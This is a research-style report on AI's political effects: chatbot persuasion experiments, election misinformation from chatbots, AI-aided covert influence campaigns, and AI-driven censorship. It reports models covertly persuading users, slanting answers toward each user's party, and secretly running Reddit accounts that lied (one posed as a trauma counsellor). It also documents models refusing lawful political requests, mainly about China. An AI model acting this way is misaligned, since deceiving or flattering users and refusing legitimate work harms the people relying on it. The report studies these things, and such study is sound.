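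Undecided voters, whom campaigns most want to reach, are among the least interested in using chatbots. In a survey described in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 9% of people undecided about their vote for Congress said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters.

### How long a shift lasts

Five weeks after the conversations about immigration in Chen and colleagues' study, between 40% and 60% of the effect remained, depending on the measure. The shift on the five-point scale fell from 0.36 to 0.21. The gain in the share of people who supported lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants fell faster, from about 13 percentage points to 5, probably because people who had moved just past "neutral" could easily move back.

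The social media pilot shows in more detail how the effect faded, because Velez and colleagues kept asking the same questions. The shift of 0.17 standard deviations fell to 0.10 after three weeks and stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on one belief faded more slowly. Participants were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations, eight weeks after the first measurement.

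The effects of conversations that rebut a specific false belief may last longer. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, cites an experiment in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. For ordinary policy opinions, it is fair to assume that 40% of the effect remains after a month. That figure would be much too high for a conversation held six months before an election, given how little of the effect survived in Hackenburg and colleagues' long follow-up.

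### The arithmetic for a whole population

Suppose that every adult sees an invitation to talk to a persuasive chatbot a month before an election. If 0.9% accept, each conversation moves opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of the shift lasts, then the average opinion in the population moves by

0.009 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.036, or about 0.04 points

Chen and colleagues reached nearly the same figure by a different method. They estimated that showing their advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, with the votes equal to 0.04% of the audience.

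The table changes one or two terms at a time:

| Situation | Uptake | Effect of a conversation (points) | Share that lasts | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement a month before the vote | 0.9% | 10 | 40% | 0.04 |
| The same, with a model twice as persuasive | 0.9% | 20 | 40% | 0.07 |
| The same advertisement on the eve of the vote | 0.9% | 10 | 100% | 0.09 |
| A default assistant that argues openly with people who consult it before voting | 20% | 10 | 100% | 2.0 |
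| The same assistant arguing covertly, with a tenth of the effect | 20% | 1 | 100% | 0.2 |

Uptake has the most room to grow. Reaching people through an assistant that a fifth of adults already consult, instead of through an advertisement, multiplies the effect on public opinion by 22, even if the model doesn't improve. Better timing can multiply the effect by 2.5 at most, and the rating scale limits how much more persuasive a conversation can become.

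The 2.0 figure is close to a worst case. It depends on the assumptions that everyone uses the same assistant, that nobody minds being lectured, and that people choosing how to vote are as easy to persuade as survey participants. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an experimental effect would remain in real online video advertising, and the median answer was 14%. If the effect of AI conversations shrinks by the same proportion, the figure falls from 2.0 to 0.28.

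The field experiment gives a rougher estimate that needs no assumption about conversations. About a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. If covert persuasion moved all of them by 1 percentage point, as it moved the participants, national support would change by 0.25 points. That is about six times the effect of the advertisement, although the form of persuasion is far weaker. The true figure could be zero or twice as high. Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views.

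### Why experimental persuasion has not appeared in public life

Tadepalli argues that if models were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, the midterm results should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli's explanation is that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't feel strongly about the subject, and treat the model as a trustworthy source.

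The polling argument is weak. Advertisements made with AI lack the back-and-forth that makes models persuasive in experiments, and polls that were wrong by four points can't show whether AI moved the vote by half a point. The text-message figures are much better evidence because they show that an actual campaign failed to start the kind of conversation that works in a study.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results. Simon argues, however, that getting people's attention and changing opinions they already hold are both harder than persuading someone who is listening.

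Linch goes further and gives a lower estimate of the models' ability. He defines persuasion broadly, including deception, building relationships and drawing mass attention, and places current models somewhere between an average person and an average professional. With moderate uncertainty, he gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

But Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what models can do. For example, OpenAI had people rate GPT-4o's arguments against ones from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, partly by lying. One posed as a trauma counsellor. The example also fits Simon's argument, since people on that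 forum have already offered their attention.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports an experiment in which models talked to 14,779 British adults. The conversations had sizeable effects on real behaviour, including signing a petition with a name and email address. This counts against one possible explanation for the gap, which is that experiments change only people's survey answers.

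Lack of attention is the most plausible explanation, but the field experiment shows that attention to a chatbot is not enough. Its participants were already talking to the bot, and the argument had little effect because they were talking about something else. If that is right, better models alone will not close the gap, though it could close if many more people began asking a chatbot what to think about an election.

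### Effects too small or slow to notice

Failing to see an effect is poor evidence against a small one. A shift of 0.25 points could decide a very close election, and no ordinary poll would detect it. Even the field experiment was barely large enough to detect the effect it found. Its standard error was 0.018 standard deviations, so it would usually have missed an effect half that size.

Widespread effects are also hard to detect. If a popular assistant leaned slightly in the same direction with all its users, researchers would have no similar group of unaffected people to compare them with.

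Slow effects are a weaker worry on present evidence, because opinions drift back. Suppose each eight weeks of covert persuasion adds 0.034 standard deviations, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives the next eight weeks. The total levels off at

0.034 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.057 standard deviations

If people forgot nothing, it would reach 0.22 in a year. The estimate therefore depends on whether repetition makes opinions last, and an eight-week study is too short to show that.

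Anyone who claims that the effects are too small to detect can explain away any lack of evidence, so the claim needs to be testable. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes to them, so outsiders can check for a change in slant by sending it the same questions every month. Several groups audited chatbots before the midterms and mostly found unintended problems.

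### Wrong answers

A mistake about a registration deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their opinions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, that had collected 151,872 answers about 63 races by late October. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into going on the wrong day. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays these figures from NPR, the American public broadcaster.

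The error rate depended more on the service than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results from the ordinary website. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI also disputed parts of NPR's findings.

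For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 voter guides. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district for an address 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. Schaul and Duncan often traced the errors to websites that appeared to be partly AI-written.

If 8% of adults, the lowest survey estimate, each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, nearly 0.5% of adults would receive a potentially misleading answer. Many would check it or notice the mistake, so far fewer would lose a vote. Some might also have made mistakes without AI. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI should be compared with what voters would otherwise do, and that few would spend hours researching in a county clerk's office. A year earlier,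 Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but AI tools have been getting more accurate.

### Answers that lean towards the user

A flattering chatbot slants its answers toward each user's own views, whereas a deliberate persuader pushes every user toward the same side. CITP looked for flattery in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the midterms. Each account received the same political questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of the answers without knowing which had been given with memory on.

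With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The lean came from what the answers emphasised; their tone and sources did not differ substantially. ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. NPR got candidate lists from four of five chatbots, but only after pressing them. Most voters' use is probably closer to a single question.

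Flattery may not explain all of the lean, since a model that remembers a user's worries about rent might reasonably give housing policy more space, which could favour one party. CITP's analysis is preliminary, and it measured the answers rather than their effect on opinion. If there is an effect, it would not show up in a national average, because Democrats and Republicans would move in opposite directions. Researchers would have to look for a widening gap between the parties.

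## AI in propaganda and influence campaigns

Most people won't talk politics with a chatbot, but they read news sites, comment threads and Telegram channels. A propagandist can post a model's writing in all of these places without disclosing its source. An influence campaign is an organised and usually concealed effort to change public opinion. It uses many short messages from sources that seem independent, rather than one long conversation. Governments and their contractors ran such campaigns long before language models existed, and by 2021 forecasters were predicting that AI would transform them. So far, models have made some parts of the work much cheaper and hardly changed others.

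### What models do at each stage

| Stage | What models contribute | What still limits the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Posts, articles and scripts in bulk | Somebody usually has to check the drafts |
| Translation | Fluent text in many languages | Local knowledge |
| Running accounts | Software that logs in, posts and imitates ordinary use | Platforms find and remove fake accounts |
| Distribution | Polished pitches to editors | The campaign needs an outlet that people already follow |
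| Gaining attention | Many versions of a message to try | Readers ignore most of them |
| Measuring response | Summaries and progress reports | Views and likes don't show what readers believe |

Bad translation used to expose influence campaigns. One Russian-run website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition of red, yellow and green parties "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. The same campaign used ChatGPT for its social media posts and instructed it to hide any sign that the operators were Russian, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

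Models have made fake accounts easier to run mainly by writing the software that manages them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for influencing Malaysian politics that an Istanbul technology company built with Claude and sold as a service. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Each account behaved normally for a while before the operators used it, and the software kept changing the cookies and IP addresses that might have exposed the account as fake.

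Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, said in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps these campaigns produce more content and translate it better, but doesn't solve their main problem of reaching people in a credible way.

Campaigns also struggle to measure their own effects. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed millions of likes and views for one official, but those counts didn't measure voters' opinions. The platform could also generate artificial views, and its operators once asked for a million of them on the prime minister's account.

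### How much cheaper a message becomes

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the cost of a short social media post with and without a model. Written by hand, a post costs w / L, where w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts they write in an hour. With a model, a person reviews drafts instead, and each usable post costs

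(w / (αL) + c) / p

Here α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, c is the price of generating a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are good enough to use.

In the middle of Musser's ranges, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts in that time, so each post costs 36 cents. If reviewing a model's draft is six times as fast as writing a post, each draft costs about 6 cents to review and 1 cent to generate. If three in four drafts are usable, a usable post costs about 9 cents.

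Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the full ranges. Writing a post by hand cost 44 cents on average. A model with 75% usable drafts reduced that cost by an average of 67%. Over 10 million posts, it saved about $3 million, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. On average, a model was worth using once a quarter of its drafts were usable.

The estimate is based on little data. The wages and output come from a few job advertisements and news reports about Russian propaganda offices, and the reviewing speed comes from studies of programmers. The price of running the model barely affects the result, because labour costs so much more. Skipping human review would cut the cost by roughly 98%, to about a cent a post. Musser thought in 2023 that few campaigns would risk this, but Anthropic found that by 2026 an operator in Bangladesh was running a fake-news pipeline with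 very little human oversight.

Musser's estimate covers only writing, and he notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more. The table shows what a 67% saving on writing does to the whole budget, if the other costs rise in step with the number of messages:

| Writing as a share of the budget | Saving on the whole campaign | Messages for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 2.5 times as many |
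| 50% | 34% | 1.5 times as many |
| 10% | 7% | 1.07 times as many |

In the bottom row, even free writing would pay for only 11% more messages, and the extra messages would still need readers.

Cheap writing may matter more because it lets new firms enter the business. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, who thought AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services. Musser's model also leaves out quality. A well-written article can cost less to distribute if an editor with an existing readership agrees to publish it.

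### Who has used models, and how far they reached

Investigators often rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 campaign stays within one community on one platform, while a Category 4 campaign has reached mainstream media. OpenAI first put a campaign in Category 5 in October 2026, because a politician had responded publicly to it, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

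The table combines Anthropic's cases with OpenAI's. The ratings for OpenAI's October cases come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

| Who ran it, according to the AI company | What the model did | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operators targeting Latin America | Mostly reports to their superiors | Peruvian and Polish press, and a member of the European Parliament | 5 |
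| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts and local news sites | 4 |
| Iranian operators, probably for hire: articles | Polished articles and pitched them under seven false names | Almost 100 articles in small and medium outlets | 4 |
| The same Iranian operators: comments | Batches of social media comments | Little engagement | 2 |
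| Russian operators promoting a fake institute | Promotional posts | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement with at least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| Unidentified operator in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | None outside its own network | 1 |

The campaigns that spread furthest used media that already had an audience. OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 covert campaigns it exposed in two and a half years. The Iranian case is the clearest comparison because the same operators used the same company's models for articles and comments, and only the articles spread.

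Anthropic placed four of the eight campaigns it rated in Category 1 or 2, three in Category 3 and one in Category 4. The ninth case involved four people who used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. Those outlets have large audiences, but the items Anthropic could match ranged from text read on air to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

An influence campaign can be placed in a high category without having many readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader after his arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites had published some of its articles.

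The Category 5 campaign owed little of its reach to AI. Its operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring a controversial nationalist. The press covered the story, and a far-right Polish politician reacted. The operators also ran a fake research centre, but much of what it published was original work by local staff who didn't know they were working for Russians, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

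AI probably helped the Iranians more. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped them write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets, which they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. The Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. But good writing can't explain every success. Another persona posted on Daily Kos, an American political site, in a community section where staff don't review posts before they appear.

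Some campaigns try to silence people instead of persuading them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit reports on a large effort to suppress dissent. The effort used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents to social media companies, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But a refusal may only send a propagandist to another model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that this operator used more than one.

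All these cases involve deception, but propagandists also use AI openly, in material that a count of covert campaigns leaves out. *Generative Propaganda*, a study based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

### Output before and after AI

DCWeekly was a propaganda website in a Russian-backed network that BBC journalists and Clemson researchers exposed in December 2023. In *Generative propaganda* (a different work from the interview study), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from before and after it adopted AI. Output doubled and the articles remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*.

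This is better evidence than a cost model because it comes from a real campaign. But it covers only one website, and a larger budget or more staff could have raised output at the same time. Doubling the number of equally persuasive articles would double the effect only if readership also doubled.

In an earlier experiment, according to Stanford HAI, researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, had GPT-3 write its own versions, and surveyed 8,221 Americans to compare how persuasive the two kinds were. Musser, citing early results, reports that lightly edited GPT-3 articles could be more persuasive than the originals. Propagandists have therefore had access to a good enough model since 2020. Larger models are only slightly more persuasive in single messages, which suggests that newer models won't make a short article much more persuasive. In *Production,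 Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they change public opinion.

### Networks of autonomous accounts

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025) warns about groups of AI agents that coordinate, join online communities and make it look as though many people agree. Such a swarm could help with the stages of an influence campaign that generating text alone does not make easier. For example, an account that had given good advice in a gardening group for a year would already have an audience when it first mentioned politics, and the agent running it could learn from the replies which messages worked.

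Older campaigns also faked agreement, but crudely. In 2025, OpenAI found a Chinese operation that wrote both posts and the replies to them (Connecticut Public, 2025). Such apparent consensus can persuade people only if someone outside the operation reads it.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as coordinated, persistent and adaptive, which excludes centrally controlled networks of fake personas and people who use AI to write posts. By that definition, there was no clear evidence in October 2026 of fully autonomous swarms running campaigns at scale, although the necessary components were improving quickly.

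Several of those components are already in use. A campaign that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used a shared AI agent that had long-term memory files and kept producing content without a person directing each session. The agent also read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, imitated him, and held live conversations with his contacts. But a committee of people approved the campaign's content. In the Bangladeshi operation, one program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts, and another queued videos up to a month ahead. The operation was highly automated but not adaptive, because videos scheduled that early couldn't be based on how the audience was reacting when they ran.

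OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes a group, probably Chinese, that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The covert Reddit experiment that Linch cites showed that AI accounts could join a real community and change minds there. So a swarm looks feasible. The lack of a confirmed one is some evidence that swarms are not yet common, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely anyone would be to notice one.

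### How much missing evidence shows

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a large, successful AI campaign is under way. If investigators would have a 90% chance of detecting such a campaign, finding none should lower the estimate to 9%. If they would have only a 30% chance, the estimate should fall only to 41%.

A well-run campaign may have quite a low chance of being discovered. The people who know most about its results don't publish them, and everyone else sees only part of it. Anthropic can see a campaign being planned on Claude but can't follow the content after it is posted. A social media company can see the accounts and how many views they get, but often can't tell whether AI wrote the posts. If the propagandist runs an open-weight model privately, no AI company sees any of the campaign.

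Sharing information helps combine these views. OpenAI began investigating one Russian campaign in Africa after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign through a tip from OpenAI. But Axios reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the State Department have each cut the offices that exchanged such information with companies.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Linvill thinks the Russians' habit of having ChatGPT write their reports helped get them caught, and more careful operators would be missing from the record. Anthropic also stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience, so their low reach partly reflects the bans.

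People also overestimate influence campaigns. Propagandists exaggerate their success to their superiors, and the Russians who targeted Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The public can also see bots where there are few. After strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company, viral posts claimed that Russian bots had gone quiet. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* checked the claims and found no notable decline. Bots may still have been active, since they didn't necessarily depend on Yandex, but the posts were not evidence of them.

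There is fairly good evidence that no influence campaign has taken over a major platform, because many people would notice. The evidence is much weaker for ruling out campaigns that work slowly in small groups, or in languages that few investigators read.

Social media companies have most of the data needed to measure the reach of influence campaigns better. For each campaign they remove, they could publish how many real people saw its posts and how often, including posts that the operators later deleted. Twitter released archives of state-linked campaigns covering parts of 2018 to 2021. Musser used them to estimate that operators in Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, but these counts don't show how many people read the tweets.

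Companies could also investigate a random sample of accounts in depth to learn how many fake accounts their ordinary detection misses. If a sample of 10,000 contained 50 fake accounts and the company had caught only 10 of them, it would be missing about 80%. Matching posts against AI companies' records would show how many of the fakes used a commercial model, though not how many used an open-weight one.

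Measuring the effect on opinion would require an experiment. A company that discovered a campaign could hide its posts from a random half of the users who would otherwise see them, then survey both halves. That would mean knowingly showing propaganda to the other half, which a company might reasonably refuse to do. It could instead remove the posts region by region, in random order over a few days, and compare the regions during the removal. This would expose fewer people but could detect only fairly large effects.

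## AI and censorship

Censorship here means removing, blocking, refusing or demoting expression because of its content, whether a state or a company does it. This deliberately broad definition covers a platform that deletes death threats as well as a government that deletes news of a protest, and it leaves open whether either is right to do so. A censor who runs a social network or a chatbot already has users, so reach hardly limits censorship, whereas a propagandist has to find readers for every message.

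Language models affect censorship in three ways. A censor can use a model to read what people post. A government or a company can restrict what a model will write. And a government that controls its country's press can influence a model without access to it, because models learn partly from state media.

### Models that read posts

Automated moderation starts with a classifier, a program that scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. The operator decides what happens at each score. A platform might delete posts above 0.95, show those between 0.8 and 0.95 to fewer people, and send those between 0.6 and 0.8 to a human reviewer. Lower thresholds catch more of the posts the operator is looking for, but also flag more posts by mistake.

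Forbidden posts are usually rare, which makes them hard to find without sweeping up innocent ones. Suppose people write a billion posts a day, a censor wants to remove 0.1% of them, and the classifier detects 99% of these targets. The censor's workload then depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent posts that the classifier flags by mistake:

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
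|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 9,990,000 | 999,000 |
| Targets as a share of flagged posts | 9% | 50% |
| Reviewers needed, at 1,000 posts a day each | about 11,000 | about 2,000 |

The better classifier catches no more targets, but it lets the censor employ 9,000 fewer people. Real classifiers can be much worse than either. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a research tool that was 91% accurate at telling sanitised Chinese text from unsanitised text. If a censor's classifier misjudged 9% of targets and 9% of other posts, only about 1% of the posts it flagged would be targets.

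The share of posts that are targets also changes with events. During a mass protest it might rise to 1%, and then half of the flagged posts would be targets even with a 1% false alarm rate. A crude classifier therefore works best during events like mass protests, when a government is most likely to want one.

Price matters as much as accuracy. At 1,000 posts a day each, it would take a million people to read a billion posts. If a post averages 100 tokens and a model costs $1 per million tokens, a model could read them all for $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year. A tenfold fall in price would bring that below $4 million, which even a poor state could afford. The censor can also use a cheap classifier to pick out the 11 million suspicious posts and have a better model reread only those. If the better model keeps 95% of the targets and 1% of the innocent posts, about 90% of what remains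 will be targets. (This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic.)

More capable models also let censors detect more kinds of content. A keyword filter can catch a dissident's name but miss a pun on it, and adding the pun to the list also blocks posts that use the word in its ordinary sense. A language model can often tell the two uses apart from the rest of the sentence. Models that process images can catch a slogan on a placard in a photo, which a text filter would miss.

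The biggest change may be in minority languages. A poor classifier that detects 80% of targets and flags 5% of innocent posts would flag about 62 innocent posts for each target it caught, if targets were again 0.1% of all posts. Officials who wanted to police posts in a minority language used to need people who spoke it, but a model that reads the language well removes that need.

All of this assumes that the censor minds false alarms. A company that sells advertising usually does, because deleting ordinary posts drives users away, but a government may not. Ten million innocent posts are only 1% of a day's total, and a state that allows no appeals can skip the human reviewers. Short deadlines also push companies to accept more false alarms. In February 2026 India cut the time that platforms have to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. Vesteinsson (2026) warns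 in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the annual survey by the American monitoring group Freedom House, that three hours leaves little time for careful evaluation, so platforms will tend to delete.

### What states are known to do

Anyone can question a chatbot, but a platform's classifiers work out of sight, so outsiders know much less about them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from announcements by China's internet regulator. In 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI and reported that two companies, 360 and DeepInsight, had improved their models for recognising meaning to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. Pan and Xu (2026) quote the announcement in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The announcement shows that the regulator wants more accurate filters, but not how accurate they became.

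Much of the harshest censorship of the past year did not depend on AI. Iran's government cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February, the longest national shutdown that Freedom House has recorded. Moscow lost mobile internet for 19 days in March. A shutdown blocks everything a government has no objection to along with what it wants to censor, but governments still choose it when they are frightened enough. Vesteinsson found that internet freedom declined in 16 of the 38 countries surveyed and improved in eight.

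### Rules on what a model may write

China regulates chatbots in unusual detail. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and may not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine social stability. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before releasing a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Pan and Xu report that the regulator counted 238 services that completed this process in 2024. The regulator also sends specialised teams to audit the answers to political questions.

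A national standard, in force since November 2025, explains how to test compliance. A translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), gives the main thresholds:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Reject a source if over 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Filtering training data | At least 96% of a manual sample of 4,000 items must pass |
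| Keyword list | At least 10,000 terms, with weekly updates |
| The model's own output | At least 90% must be free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | A bank of at least 500 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | A bank of at least 500 |
| Users | Suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden content |

The 5% rule applies to a whole source, such as a website. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles broke the rules, the developer would have to leave out its sports and science pages too. A model trained this way may know less about many subjects that nobody set out to censor.

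The bank of questions that a model must not refuse has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't comply by training the model to refuse every question about China. Because the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, developers have a reason to steer its answers as well as to train it to refuse some questions.

According to a commercial summary by Tech Jack Solutions, testers sample 300 of the questions a model should refuse, and the model must decline at least 95% of them. It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. CSET doubts that the more demanding ones are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

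Other governments have mostly regulated particular harms. In February 2026 Britain extended its law on sexual images made without the subject's consent to cover AI tools, which Vesteinsson considers a justified response to a real problem. But officials can misuse a narrow law. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí banned unauthorised AI imitations of a person and deliberate AI disinformation, with an exemption for journalism. In May its authorities arrested two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

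### Filters and trained refusals

A company can enforce a rule by putting a filter around the model or by training the model to refuse, which changes its weights. A filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. When certain questions set off the filter on Baidu's Ernie Bot, the service suggested a new topic and erased the conversation.

The difference between a filter and a trained refusal matters most when people abroad use a model. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids the filter, which runs on the company's servers, but trained refusals come with every copy, including copies inside products whose customers have never heard of the original developer.

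### How often models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time.

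Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models in the accuracy test. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so general weakness or caution can't explain the whole gap. The timing also fits a legal explanation, since ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 measures took effect. That is only one model, though, and its academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu say that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals.

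A better way to isolate political sensitivity is to change only the country in a request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set otherwise identical versions in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
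|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave one user a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused to help with organising people more often (60%) than with expressing an opinion (33%). This held even for activity in support of the government, where they refused 54% of the time for organising and 24% for opinions. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors removed posts that could bring people together but left a good deal of criticism online, partly because the leadership can learn from complaints what is going wrong.

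The models drew that distinction less sharply, refusing an average of 42% of requests that merely criticised a government across the three settings. Yet when the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models correctly labelled 95% of the criticism as not mobilising anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because leaving forbidden content available is worse for them than blocking permitted content.

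In Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and requests set abroad shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models evaded more questions without openly refusing. They deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. A study that counts only explicit refusals would miss these deflections.

The difference between countries is less clear for requests that are actually harmful. The researchers compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests, but with only eight models, this difference could easily be due to chance.

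Russian models, like Chinese ones, are reluctant to answer some questions in the local language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when prompted in Russian. Some apparent refusals across the study were only statements that the model had no information about the person.

### Foreign speech laws in American models

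American models refused 23% of requests set in China, which is surprising because no Chinese law requires them to. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found the same pattern more widely. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten commercial models for material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries.

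According to AEI, the tests ran in March 2026 from Australia, where the material was legal. The Board calls the result "censorship-by-proxy".

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five for one about Donald Trump (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Five attempts is a small sample, but a split this complete would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material about any country, so such refusals are not inevitable in language models.

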